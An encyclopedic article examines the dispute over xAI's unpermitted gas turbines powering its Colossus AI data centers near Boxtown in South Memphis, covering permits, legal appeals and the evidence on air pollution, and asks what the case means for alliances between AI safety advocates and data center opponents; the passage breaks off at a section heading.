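# The xAI Colossus gas turbine dispute in Memphis as a test case for AI safety alliances

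## The neighborhood, the company and the question of an alliance

The Colossus gas turbine dispute is a conflict over air pollution from AI data centers in and near South Memphis, Tennessee. Since 2024 xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, has powered these data centers with dozens of gas turbines, many of them without air permits. Residents and environmental justice groups, which oppose the concentration of pollution in poor and minority neighborhoods, have fought the turbines before regulators. In April 2026 the NAACP, a national civil rights organization, sued xAI in federal court. People who worry about severe harm from advanced AI are also asking whether they should work with opponents of data centers, and the dispute bears on that question.

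### South Memphis and Boxtown

Boxtown is a small, mostly Black neighborhood in the southwest corner of Memphis. *Boxtown*, by Ford, Weinman and Weinman, traces it to freed people who settled there shortly after the Emancipation Proclamation of 1863. The name dates from the 1920s, when people built houses from timber and packing that railroad workers dumped near a boxcar yard. In 1960 the city proposed to annex the area as part of an urban renewal program led by the Memphis Housing Authority. The city promised the 5,800 residents sewers, street lights, and police and fire service in return for city taxes. The annexation would also add a new $123 million power plant and the nearby refineries to the city's tax base.

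The city annexed Boxtown in two steps, in 1968 and 1971. Residents began paying the city, but many got no water or sewer lines. They sued in 1975 and dropped the suit a year later, when the city promised $3.7 million in improvements. In 1979 a local newspaper found 76-year-old Alma Adams still fetching drinking water from taps in her neighbors' yards. Ford and colleagues report that officials later secured $12 million in federal development money, of which the city allotted Boxtown $1.7 million. Residents already had this history with the city when officials gave assurances about the turbines.

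Almost all of Shelby County's heavy industry is in southwest Memphis, the environmental health researcher Chunrong Jia told KFF Health News. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Promise of "The Peace of Plenty"*, a sympathetic profile of the local organizer KeShaun Pearson, counts 17 facilities around Boxtown that release toxic pollution, including the Valero oil refinery and plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company. The profile puts xAI's first data center a few miles from Boxtown, while an opinion article in Common Dreams puts it one mile away.

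Pearson also recalls learning that the cancer rate in South Memphis was four times the national average. That figure goes back to *Air toxics concentrations, source identification, and health risks* (Jia and Foran, 2013), which estimated cancer risk from air pollution and did not count actual cancers. Jia and Foran sampled the air at one central site every six days from June 2008 to January 2010. From the concentrations of 13 carcinogens, they calculated a cumulative cancer risk of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 230 extra cancers for every million people exposed, against a national average of 50 per million. They attributed 57% of the risk to vehicles and other mobile sources and only 14% to industry. The figure is good evidence that the air was unusually bad long before xAI came, but it doesn't show that residents get cancer four times as often or that factories are the main cause.

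When the NAACP threatened to sue xAI, it cited the recent naming of Memphis as an "asthma capital". The Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America's *2026 Asthma Capitals* (2026) ranks the Memphis metropolitan area 61st of 100, with fewer asthma patients than average but the tenth-highest rate of asthma deaths. This may be because many people with asthma in Memphis go untreated, and the foundation estimates prevalence from the claims records of people who sought care. The ranking covers whole metropolitan areas, so it cannot show how common or deadly asthma is in Boxtown.

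The American Lung Association's *Over 400,000 Kids in Tennessee Are Breathing Unhealthy Air* (2026) gives Shelby County an F for ozone, the main part of smog, with 9.8 unhealthy days a year, the worst result in Tennessee. The grade covers 2022 to 2024, and xAI's first generators arrived in June 2024, so it mostly describes the air before xAI began adding exhaust to it.

The neighborhood had also recently defeated the Byhalia Connection, a 49-mile crude oil pipeline that Valero and Plains All American Pipeline announced in late 2019. The Spokesman-Review's *Under pressure, company cancels Tennessee pipeline* reported that the planned route ran under poor, predominantly Black neighborhoods and over an aquifer that supplies a million people with drinking water. The Memphis newsroom MLK50 reported that at first hardly anyone objected except the Boxtown Neighborhood Association. Then residents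 founded Memphis Community Against the Pipeline, and the companies canceled the project in July 2021. Justin J. Pearson, a co-founder and KeShaun's brother, spoke in Good Morning America's *Memphis community celebrates after crude oil pipeline proposal scrapped* of "people who were called the path of least resistance".

The group kept its initials and became Memphis Community Against Pollution (MCAP). The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit, had represented it and two other opponents of the pipeline, according to SELC's *Victory for Southwest Memphis*. xAI therefore came to a place that already had an opposition with legal help and one victory.

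### xAI and the two Colossus sites

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. It is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, and its main product is the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October 2026 it became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, after President Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The company was called xAI for most of the dispute, and that is still the simplest name to use.

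Colossus 1 occupies an abandoned Electrolux appliance factory on Paul R. Lowry Road, in an industrial park in southwest Memphis. Construction began in the spring of 2024. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 share offering, the first group of chips was running after 122 days, while a new 100-megawatt data center normally takes about two years. *Colossus 1* (2026), a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the site at 340 megawatts of "IT power", the electricity used by the computing hardware, excluding cooling. The site has the computing capacity of about 276,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit for such comparisons.

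Colossus 2 is larger and more spread out. One building is on Tulane Road in Whitehaven, a neighborhood of Memphis, and another is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines are also in Southaven, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant, and xAI sends their electricity to the buildings over its own lines. This puts the data center partly in Tennessee and the source of its pollution in Mississippi, under a different regulator. xAI may have chosen this arrangement to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

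Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 as the second-largest AI data center that the group tracked in November 2026. Its capacity was about 946 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about 1,530 megawatts in 2027. These estimates are based largely on satellite images of cooling equipment, and the group reports that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. SpaceX gives a figure of about 1,000 megawatts of "compute power" for both Colossus sites together. This is less than Epoch AI's total, but Epoch AI takes the phrase to cover only the servers that hold the chips. By either count, each site is a training campus, meaning that it is large enough to train a frontier model and not merely to serve users.

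### Why a data center brings its own turbines

A utility cannot connect a load of this size quickly, because it may have to build substations and lines and sometimes find new generation. The connection at the old Electrolux factory could carry only 8 megawatts. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, offered 50, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, but Musk wanted 150. The full 150 megawatts arrived in November 2024, some months after the first chips had started up.

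Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on their own side of the electricity meter. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that follows energy and data center projects, describes xAI as the first to do this for a major data center and as a model that many other companies have since copied. Utilities had told Musk's team that a connection would take years, and in Virginia, where data centers are densest, the wait was more than five years. xAI needed four months using mobile gas generators. As of May 2026, Colossus 2 had no utility power.

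A lab racing its competitors can obviously use those years. SpaceX told investors that the key constraints on the growth of AI are now physical, and counted power generation among them. xAI's owners therefore place a very high value on turbines that can run before the grid connection is ready, which is relevant to judging the company's conduct over permits.

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns natural gas in it, and uses the hot expanding gas to spin blades that drive a generator. The heat also makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and, in sunlight, help form ozone, which Memphis already had too much of. Incomplete burning leaves carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, a carcinogen. More than a decade earlier, Jia and Foran had attributed 19% of the cancer risk in southwest Memphis to formaldehyde. Turbines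 also emit fine particles. Operators can remove most of the NOx with selective catalytic reduction, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, turning the NOx into nitrogen and water.

### The law in a few terms

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires a company to obtain a preconstruction permit before building a large, or "major", new source of pollution. Whether a source is major depends on its potential to emit, which is the most it could release in a year at full permitted operation. This can be calculated without measuring smokestack emissions. Opponents in Memphis cite a threshold of 250 tons a year for NOx, as the news story *Permit for xAI's data center blatantly violates Clean Air Act, NAACP says* reported.

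Reuters made a similar calculation for 30 of the Southaven turbines, using manufacturers' data. Running all year at 80% of capacity, these turbines could release close to 2,500 tons of NOx, 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide and 22 tons of formaldehyde, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. The NOx figure is ten times the threshold, and it covers only about half the plant. These estimates of potential emissions do not measure what people in Southaven or Boxtown breathed.

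Because the definition includes the word "permitted," a company can bring its potential to emit under the threshold, and so escape the stricter review, by accepting binding limits on its hours or emissions. If it goes through that review, it must install the best available control technology, which the regulator chooses case by case after considering cost. For a gas turbine, this often means selective catalytic reduction. The company must also wait for a decision on its application. The law gives the agency up to a year once the application is complete, about three times as long as xAI took to get Colossus 1 running.

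Most of the legal dispute concerns a claimed exemption for temporary sources, which would let a portable turbine run for up to about a year without an air permit. According to Cleanview, the Mississippi regulator accepts this exemption for turbines on trailers. SELC responds that under federal law a turbine that cannot move under its own power is stationary, even if it is on a trailer.

If regulators do not enforce the Act, people affected by a violation can ask a federal court to do so through a citizen suit, after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP used this route over the turbines in Southaven. According to its notice, which Earthjustice has published, the turbines' potential NOx emissions are well above the major-source threshold.

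### The parties

MCAP, led by its president, KeShaun Pearson, has been the most visible local opponent. Other opponents include Young, Gifted & Green, an environmental justice group, and Tigers Against Pollution, a student group at the University of Memphis. The NAACP brought national influence and members on both sides of the state line. Its lawyers come from SELC and Earthjustice, a national environmental law nonprofit. Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution* introduces one of the people behind the Mississippi case, the Rev. Robert Tipton Jr., who has personal reasons to worry about pollutants that damage the lungs.

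The Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, recruited xAI and has defended it since. The Chamber's president and the head of the city utility signed nondisclosure agreements with the company, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation reports that the city council, the county commissioners and TVA's board had no part in the negotiations. Pearson learned of the project on June 5, 2024, at the end of an hour-long meeting with Mayor Paul Young about environmental justice, minutes before the news became public.

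The Chamber later mailed residents a list of nine agencies with authority over the site. ProPublica found that only two of them, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Shelby County Health Department, clearly oversee the site's effect on air quality and public health. The Health Department issues air permits in Memphis. In Southaven, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) issues them, and it dealt with an xAI affiliate named MZX Tech. The Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported that hundreds of people came to denounce the company's practices at MDEQ's February 2026 hearing on a permit for more than 40 permanent turbines.

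### AI safety advocates and what Memphis can test

AI safety advocates are people and organizations mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, such as a loss of human control over it or its use for catastrophic attacks. One such organization, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter in March 2023 asking labs to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. Musk signed it the same month he founded xAI.

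Some of these advocates see possible allies in the people who fight data centers. Outsiders can do little about an algorithm they never see, but a frontier model needs a training campus, which is visible from space and requires land, power and permits that neighbors can contest at a hearing or in court. The neighbors also have a present injury that a judge will recognize and a vote where the campus stands, which safety advocates mostly lack. In return, safety advocates could offer money and knowledge of how the labs work. But the two groups want different things. If xAI ran its data centers on clean power with every permit in order, that would resolve much of MCAP's complaint but do nothing for someone who fears the model itself.

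Memphis is a fair test of this reasoning because it has a frontier lab, a long regulatory record and an opposition that was organized before the lab came. The record shows how xAI acted when a legal requirement conflicted with its schedule, which raises the question of whether a lab would treat AI safety rules the same way. Anthropic, which presents itself as a lab unusually concerned with safety, is also involved because it agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1. Another question is whether safety advocates came to the hearings, paid for lawyers or air monitors, or even mentioned the turbines in public during the dispute.

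## Colossus 1: turbines first, permit later

Ted Townsend, president of the Greater Memphis Chamber, announced Colossus at a press conference on June 5, 2024. He called it the largest investment by a newcomer in the city's history and praised the "lightning speed" of his staff. *xAI's Memphis Neighbors Push for Facts and Fairness* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the district's city council member told a Guardian reporter she learned of the project from the evening news. Residents soon noticed gas turbines outside the old Electrolux factory.

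xAI got its first chips running in 122 days partly because of these turbines, as Taft (2025), in *Despite Protests, Elon Musk Secures Air Permit for xAI*, reported for WIRED. Musk said much the same in February 2025, when he launched a new version of Grok: the company had "trailer after trailer of generators" beside the building and would use them until utility power came.

The first protests that summer were about secrecy, electricity and water. Local groups asked the city's leaders to deny xAI its 150 megawatts of grid power and to hold a public review. The Memphis Flyer reported that Paul Klein of the Climate Reality Project's Memphis chapter wanted xAI to put its promises about wastewater into a "legally enforceable community benefit agreement".

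### Eighteen turbines and an empty file

On July 19, 2024, SELC asked the county for any air permit records at the factory's address. On August 1, a county attorney passed on the Health Department's answer that it had no permit applications and no notes of any meeting about xAI. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) then revealed that the turbines had no air permit. A source close to xAI told the newspaper the company could run them "by right for 364 days".

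SELC's attorneys objected in an August 26 letter to the Health Department on behalf of MCAP, the Sierra Club, and Young, Gifted & Green. In *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), Anderson, Garcia and Harrell counted at least 18 turbines totaling about 100 megawatts. They suspected that the 364-day claim rested on an exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that covers some portable machines. Under the Clean Air Act, an engine that must meet the federal standards for new stationary sources is not a nonroad engine. Those standards apply to gas turbines above a certain size, measured by the heat of the fuel they burn, even if the turbines are on trailers. The four largest turbines at the site were about 15 times that size.

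The attorneys also reminded the department that in December 2021 it had ordered another business without a permit, Planter's Gin Company, to stop operating immediately. They asked it to do the same with xAI.

The department had already asked the EPA for a statement that such turbines need no permit for 364 days. Its director, Michelle Taylor, wrote that this "would be advantageous to all parties concerned", according to *'How come I can't breathe?'* (Wittenberg, 2025), the fullest account of this first year. Later that August the department announced that the EPA agreed it had no authority over the turbines, because they were temporary.

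The EPA was less definite in writing. In November 2024 its regional air director, Denisse Diaz, told Taylor that the agency understood the turbines would stop within a few months, but that it needed more information and would conduct a formal review. Diaz also suggested that the county monitor the air around the site, which it had not done by May 2025.

It is also unclear when the department formed its view. Taylor said her office first heard of the turbines when SELC asked for the permit, but Townsend said the department "was involved from day one". If Taylor is right, the county adopted the exemption after the turbines had started running, so nobody could have checked beforehand whether they qualified.

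### Thirty-five turbines

In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines of 16 megawatts each, which it meant to keep permanently. At the end of March SELC had the site photographed from the air, and the pictures showed 35 turbines. Mayor Paul Young responded that he had spoken to xAI and that only 15 were running, with the others held in reserve.

On April 24, SELC flew over the site again with a thermal camera and found 33 turbines giving off significant heat, more than twice the mayor's number. Thermal images don't measure how much electricity a turbine is producing, but a turbine that is only in storage should be cold. The images are therefore strong evidence that the mayor's statement was wrong, at least on that day. In June, Young wrote in the Commercial Appeal, a Memphis newspaper, that xAI was running 21 turbines, according to a reposted copy of *Despite Protests, Elon Musk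 Secures Air Permit for xAI*. That was six more than the company had applied for.

SELC calculated from manufacturers' specifications that the 35 turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of NOx a year. This is five to eight times the 250-ton threshold for a "major" source, and would make xAI a larger NOx source than either the gas-fired power plant across the street or the nearby oil refinery.

SELC's estimate in August 2024 had been about 130 tons, well under the threshold. Its attorneys argued then that the turbines needed an ordinary local permit, not that xAI had built a major source. The number of turbines later roughly doubled, but the estimate rose at least ninefold. xAI had brought in larger machines, and some models on the site emit much more NOx for the same amount of exhaust. The early estimate also relied on one manufacturer's emissions guarantee for the 14 smaller turbines, though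 SELC could not confirm their model.

### The hearing and the Chamber's campaign

In late April the Chamber held a webinar to answer residents' concerns. It introduced Shannon Lynn as an expert with decades of experience in environmental compliance, but nobody mentioned that Lynn was also the consultant named on xAI's permit application. He told the audience that temporary sources can stay in place for up to 364 days and "are not subject to permitting requirements". He said xAI would keep seven of the turbines already on the site, add eight more, and gradually remove the other 28 as it finished two substations.

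Lynn's own figures weaken the case for the exemption. Bruce Buckheit, a former director of air enforcement at the EPA, argued that the seven turbines xAI meant to keep were never temporary and needed a permit and pollution controls from the start. "You don't just get that first year for free," he told Wittenberg. For the other turbines, he thought the county should have asked for proof that they would be removed within a year. John Walke, a former EPA lawyer now at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, went further and said that machines this large need permits however long they stay, which was also SELC's position.

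The Health Department held its permit hearing on April 25 at Fairley High School. Organizers estimated that about 500 people came. Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, read a statement about the company's plans for low emissions, but the crowd booed so loudly that few could hear it. He left before the public comments began. Every speaker after him opposed the permit. Alexis Humphreys of Boxtown held up her asthma inhaler and asked why she could not breathe at home when the officials could breathe at theirs.

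By then the Chamber was handling public relations for xAI. ProPublica found that it had assigned five employees to give the company "round-the-clock concierge service" and had hosted at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project, but none that were open to the public. Shortly before the hearing, someone distributed unsigned glossy flyers in the Black neighborhoods near the site, and nobody has claimed responsibility for them.

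The Chamber did put its name on the mailer it sent to residents in mid-June. In it, the Chamber said xAI was in "full compliance" with all regulations and listed nine agencies with "regulatory oversight and authority" over the site. Two of them, the city utility and the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation, told reporters that they had no such authority, although the state agency had issued a permit related to construction and stormwater. Five others had authority over matters such as fire safety, zoning and whistleblower complaints. The remaining two, the EPA and the Health Department, oversaw air pollution, and the two sides disputed whether xAI was complying with air pollution law.

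Bobby White, the Chamber's head of government affairs, wrote the text. He said he had used the word "regulatory" loosely and wanted to show that xAI consulted people before it came. In a July webinar, the Chamber showed the same nine logos under a weaker claim, that xAI had come with the oversight, input "and/or strategic alignment" of these bodies.

### Notice, permit and catalysts

The NAACP wrote to the Health Department and the utility on May 29, 2025, asking for an emergency order to stop xAI's operations or, failing that, for citations (NAACP, *xAI Data Center*, 2025). According to the Tri-State Defender, the utility replied that it had no authority over turbines and had to serve any customer in its territory.

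On June 17, SELC sent xAI a 60-day notice of intent to sue on the NAACP's behalf. xAI answered that its temporary units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws" (Fortune, 2025). SELC's Patrick Anderson replied that no 364-day exemption existed for turbines and that, in any case, more than 364 days had passed. The company had begun removing smaller turbines by then, but the NAACP's *Elon Musk’s xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025) notes that it had also just installed three larger ones.

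The Health Department granted the permit for 15 turbines on July 2. It had received more than 1,000 public comments, according to Hardiman's *Despite community concern, xAI gets air-emissions permit* (2025). A satellite image from July 1 still showed at least 24 turbines at the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025).

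The permit allows up to 247 megawatts of generation and requires pollution controls. A reposted news report, *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*, lists the limits for any 12-month period as 87 tons of NOx, 94 tons of carbon monoxide, 73 tons of particles and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde. The formaldehyde limit is just under the 10 tons a year at which federal law treats a site as a major source of a hazardous air pollutant.

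Selective catalytic reduction accounts for most of the difference in NOx. Without it, the turbine model that xAI wanted to keep emits exhaust with about 9 parts per million of NOx. The limit with it is 2, so the catalyst has to remove about 78%. If the turbines burn the same amount of fuel, the tonnage falls in the same proportion, so the permit's 87 tons would be about 390 tons without catalysts. That would put the same 15 turbines over the 250-ton threshold for a major source.

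The Greater Memphis Chamber advertised a 92% reduction. This is also correct, but the Chamber was comparing the 2 parts per million with the federal limit of 25, not with what these turbines would otherwise emit.

### The appeal

SELC appealed the permit on July 16 for the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green. The groups wanted the county's Air Pollution Control Board to cancel the permit and declare that large gas turbines can never count as nonroad engines (NAACP, 2025). In its reply to public comments, the Health Department had said that xAI's temporary turbines were nonroad engines and therefore exempt. SELC feared that any company could now install large turbines without telling anyone, as long as it called them temporary.

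They also argued that the department had issued the wrong kind of permit. It had treated the 15 turbines as a new minor source, as if nothing else stood on the site. But at least 11 other turbines were still there on July 2, and these alone could emit 560 tons of NOx a year, according to passages from the appeal in *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous compilation of documents from the dispute. If those turbines needed permits, xAI was enlarging an existing major source and should have gone through the stricter review. Because xAI had already agreed to install catalysts, that review would probably have mattered less for pollution controls than for the delay and the required study of the effect on the city's air.

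xAI called the appeal "baseless" and "politically driven" in a statement to the television station WREG. It also announced that it had shut down all the temporary turbines and was running only those covered by the permit.

The board heard the case for about seven hours on December 15, 2025, at the University of Memphis. No member of the public had signed up to speak for xAI, so the chairman called on people whose names the company had supplied, according to the Memphis Flyer. One of them, the head of a local workforce board, praised xAI's work on jobs and training. According to the Tri-State Defender, xAI's lawyer told the board that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". The department's lawyer agreed that it was ambiguous but said the EPA had told the department that such turbines needed no permit.

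The board dismissed the appeal by 6 votes to 1, with L. Yu Lin dissenting. It considered the question moot because the unpermitted turbines were gone, and SELC could bring the matter back if they returned. Anderson thought the board should have settled the law and said that it had "kicked the can down the road". Some members evidently had doubts too. The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025) reported that a change of policy on turbines might follow. A month later the EPA stated in a new rule that even portable turbines of this kind need permits.

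### The local case for xAI

Memphis is a poor city that had been losing people, and xAI offered it $12 billion of investment without asking for a tax break. The Chamber expected about 500 well-paid jobs, plus tens of millions of dollars in city and county property taxes in the first year and as much as $100 million in the next. White told residents that the city could not afford to let such companies go to Mississippi instead. He thought xAI had followed the existing pollution rules, and that activists who disliked the result should try to change them.

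Mayor Young told a local television station that the only thing he cared about was "What can we get out of the deal?" His answer was tax money for the neighborhoods around the site and a water-reuse plant that the city had wanted for eight or nine years.

In *Enviros Head To Memphis For Another Attack On American Industry*, the energy consultant David Blackmon argued that portable gas turbines were a reasonable temporary source of power while xAI waited for a grid connection, because it needed electricity around the clock and wind and solar could not supply that. He also cited a study that the city commissioned in June 2025, which found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured. SELC objected that the study had not tested for ozone.

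These are serious arguments for having the data center in Memphis, but weaker ones for running the turbines without permits. The investment and taxes would have been the same if xAI had applied for its permit first, unless the delay had sent the company elsewhere. The Chamber clearly thought speed was a large part of what it was offering. "The AI race is just that, it's a race," Townsend said, though he added that Memphis had to run it within the law.

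xAI and the city have kept their promises unevenly:

| Promise | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Catalysts on the permanent turbines | The permit requires them. On the day it was issued, eight of the 15 turbines were already running, with suitable controls by SELC's account. |
| Removal of the temporary turbines | xAI reported it complete in July 2025, and SELC confirms that they left. |
| Tax money for nearby neighborhoods | In August 2025 the city council set aside 25% of the city's tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to its sites. |
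| An $80 million water-reuse plant | The project was on hold in April 2026, with no date for completion. |

The Chamber also said that the 15 turbines would serve only as emergency backup, second to a bank of batteries. The permit does not require this, and SELC points out that xAI is allowed to run the turbines day and night. By the end of summer 2025, the site was using both the permitted turbines and TVA electricity, according to the notice that Earthjustice published before the later lawsuit.

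Under the council's arrangement, a public board advises on how to spend the tax money but has no say over the turbines. At its first meeting, in March 2026, the board elected KeShaun Pearson, xAI's best-known local opponent, as chairman. Pearson welcomed the programs that the money could pay for, but said that it was no substitute for people's lives.

The water plant was the mayor's strongest argument. It would cool Colossus, a TVA power plant and a steel mill with treated wastewater that the city now discharges into the Mississippi River, which would spare the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. The Chamber put the saving at 4.745 billion gallons a year, or 13 million gallons every day. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) records that an xAI affiliate applied for a state operating permit.

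In April 2026 an engineer on the project said its timeline was "just unknown". xAI responded that it was prioritizing more immediate work at the site and that its plans for the plant "have not changed", according to the Memphis Flyer. The saving the Chamber had advertised since 2025 had therefore not begun. Klein had wanted promises of this kind in an enforceable agreement in the summer of 2024.

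### What the opponents won

xAI is now allowed to emit at most 87 tons of NOx a year from Colossus 1, at least 93% less than the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) estimated for the 35 turbines there in April 2025. The opponents can claim some of the credit. Without SELC's flights, the public might not have known how many turbines there were, and SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* stresses that xAI removed the last unpermitted ones after the notice of intent to sue.

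The threat of a lawsuit probably sped up the removal of the temporary turbines, which xAI had already planned, but it's hard to know how much difference the notice made. Lynn had said in April that the turbines would leave when the substations were ready, and xAI had removed a few before the notice arrived. He gave no date, though, and at least 24 turbines remained on July 1. Two weeks later, xAI said that every temporary turbine was out of use.

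The opponents failed to stop the permit or to get a ruling on whether the turbines' first year of operation had been legal. The NAACP had asked for penalties, but the Health Department imposed none because it held that the temporary turbines had not needed a permit. Meanwhile, xAI had used power from those turbines to train a new version of Grok.

On July 15, 2025, Mayo told the Rotary Club of Memphis that to power its second data center, xAI was "copying and pasting what we did" at the first, E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* reported. The next day, SELC filed its appeal and an xAI affiliate bought the old power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, where the Shelby County board has no authority.

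## What is known about the pollution

The neighborhoods nearest Colossus 1 had no permanent air monitor when xAI arrived, and still had none a year later. The evidence about pollution there comes from satellites, two days of ground sampling and a computer model. The evidence for Southaven is mainly calculations. Both critics and defenders of xAI have drawn firmer conclusions than this evidence supports.

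### Nitrogen dioxide seen from space

Nitrogen dioxide, the component of NOx that federal air standards limit directly, absorbs sunlight, so satellites can detect it. At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, compared satellite readings over South Memphis before and after June 2024, when xAI's project began. In August 2025, TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* reported their finding that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3%. Peak levels had risen by 79% in the area immediately around the data center and by 9% in Boxtown.

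Fu and Sun used two instruments, the European Space Agency's Tropomi and NASA's TEMPO. Tropomi passes over once a day, while TEMPO stays above North America and takes hourly readings in daylight. Fu and Sun discarded cloudy readings and outliers, then adjusted for the weather, since wind and heat change the concentration of a gas even when emissions stay the same.

These instruments measure the total nitrogen dioxide in a column of air, which NASA defines as reaching from the surface to a height of about 10 km. In polluted places most of the gas is near the ground, so this total is a reasonable guide to what people breathe, but a 79% rise in it could mean a larger or smaller rise at street level.

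The 79% figure is also fragile because it compares the highest hourly value in one period with the highest in another. A single unusual hour can change a maximum, and a longer record is more likely to include such an hour. TEMPO was launched only in April 2023, so the period before xAI is short. Fu and Sun had good reason to look at peaks, because high concentrations do more harm. But a measure such as the level exceeded in the worst 5% of hours would have served the same purpose and depended less on chance.

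Fu and Sun thought the change likely reflected both xAI's turbines and heavier use of the Allen plant, a TVA gas plant nearby, and they noted that traffic may have contributed. Some of Allen's extra exhaust may be due to the data center, since TVA allocated xAI power equal to about 13% of the plant's capacity in 2024. Fu and Sun compared the area only with its own past. A second comparison, with a part of Memphis far from both the turbines and Allen, would have helped to rule out citywide changes. The analysis is fair evidence that nitrogen dioxide rose near the site, but weak evidence of how much the turbines added.

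### The city's two days of tests

The city of Memphis hired a consulting firm, EnSafe, to test the air on June 13 and 16, 2025. EnSafe ran samplers for 10 to 13 hours a day at City Hall, the Links golf course in Whitehaven and Macedonia Missionary Baptist Church in Boxtown. It tested for ten pollutants, including nitrogen dioxide, formaldehyde and particles, but not for ozone. The city reported no dangerous levels. In its news release, the city called the findings "only a snapshot in time" and also "definitive and reassuring", according to MLK50 (2025). xAI welcomed the results in a statement to the Memphis Flyer.

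The original results table, *Memphis air testing* (2025), fits the first description much better than the second. Of 54 laboratory results, 53 were below the smallest amount the laboratory could reliably quantify. The exception was formaldehyde at City Hall, measured at 0.0038 parts per million. *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* (De Chant, 2025) described this as within the expected range for a city. A separate instrument tracked carbon monoxide minute by minute and never showed more than 2 parts per million, well under the federal limits.

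Such a result is reassuring only if the laboratory's limit is low. For nitrogen dioxide the limit was 19 to 25 parts per billion, below the federal annual standard of 53, so average levels on those days were acceptable. For particles it was 31 to 42 micrograms per cubic meter (µg/m³). The annual standard that the EPA set for fine particles in 2024 is 9, so the air in Boxtown could have contained three times that concentration without a measurable result.

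The 12-hour samples could also hide short peaks. If nitrogen dioxide reached the federal one-hour standard of 100 parts per billion for one hour and stayed at 5 for the other eleven, the average would be about 13, too low for the laboratory to quantify.

Critics focused on the wind. The church is about two miles east-southeast of xAI, so exhaust would reach it mainly on a wind from the west-northwest, but EnSafe's field notes record winds from the south and south-southwest for most of the sampling. Krystal Pollitt, an epidemiologist at Yale, told MLK50 that "the design was just flawed," although she called the range of pollutants tested excellent. The notes also record a light west wind on the evening of June 13, which may have carried some exhaust toward the church.

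EnSafe also placed the samplers poorly. It put the one in Boxtown under the church stairs and the one in Whitehaven against a brick wall to keep them out of the rain. Pollitt said a good monitor needs open air around it. Even with better placement, two days of sampling would have been too few to show how the neighborhood's air had changed.

### A model that found little change

Chunrong Jia, who had estimated the area's cancer risk in 2013, also studied the turbines, with Titu and Batbaatar. In September 2025 or soon after, they reported in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* that air pollution had become only slightly worse. They combined a dispersion model, satellite estimates of fine particles and ground measurements.

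A dispersion model calculates how pollution from a stack spreads and thins out, based on the amount emitted and on wind and other weather data. Jia and colleagues used a model recommended by the EPA to estimate the effects on Boxtown, 2.5 miles east of the site, and Riverview, a neighborhood 6.8 miles to the northeast that was already a pollution hot spot. They calculated that nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide and carbon monoxide would stay well below national standards, and that fine particles would rise by about 1% in an area where they already exceeded the standard.

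The result depends heavily on the model's inputs. The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality* reported that Jia used xAI's permit application, which covered 15 of the more than 30 turbines then on the site. The published inputs include 94 tons of carbon monoxide a year, which matches the limit in the permit xAI later received for 15 turbines with catalysts. SELC's NOx estimate for the 35 turbines on site in April 2025 was 14 to 23 times that permit's NOx limit. Mayor Young's administration had asked for Jia's work but did not pay for it.

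The model is a much better description of the plant that xAI planned to keep than of the one it ran in its first year. Jia acknowledged this weakness, citing "huge uncertainty" because the data came from the company, TIME reported. The finding also assumes that the turbines work normally. A failed catalyst would let far more NOx through until somebody fixed it.

Jia and colleagues then compared satellite estimates of fine particles from before and after September 1, 2024, and found no significant change. This is consistent with their model but is a weak test of it, because a 1% rise is about 0.1 µg/m³ and fine particle levels vary by far more than that from day to day. The result also doesn't contradict Fu and Sun, who looked at nitrogen dioxide, because uncontrolled gas turbines emit much more NOx than particles.

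The ground measurements came from the city's own two days of tests. Jia and colleagues wrote that these closely matched the model for fine particles, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and formaldehyde. They acknowledged that the laboratory's methods were too insensitive for benzene and several other pollutants. The city's table shows that the methods were also too insensitive to quantify particles, nitrogen dioxide or formaldehyde in Boxtown. The tests would have missed a rise in particles a hundred times larger than the one in the model. The agreement is therefore much weaker support than it sounds, and the university study and the city's tests should not count as two independent findings.

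### What the Southaven turbines could emit

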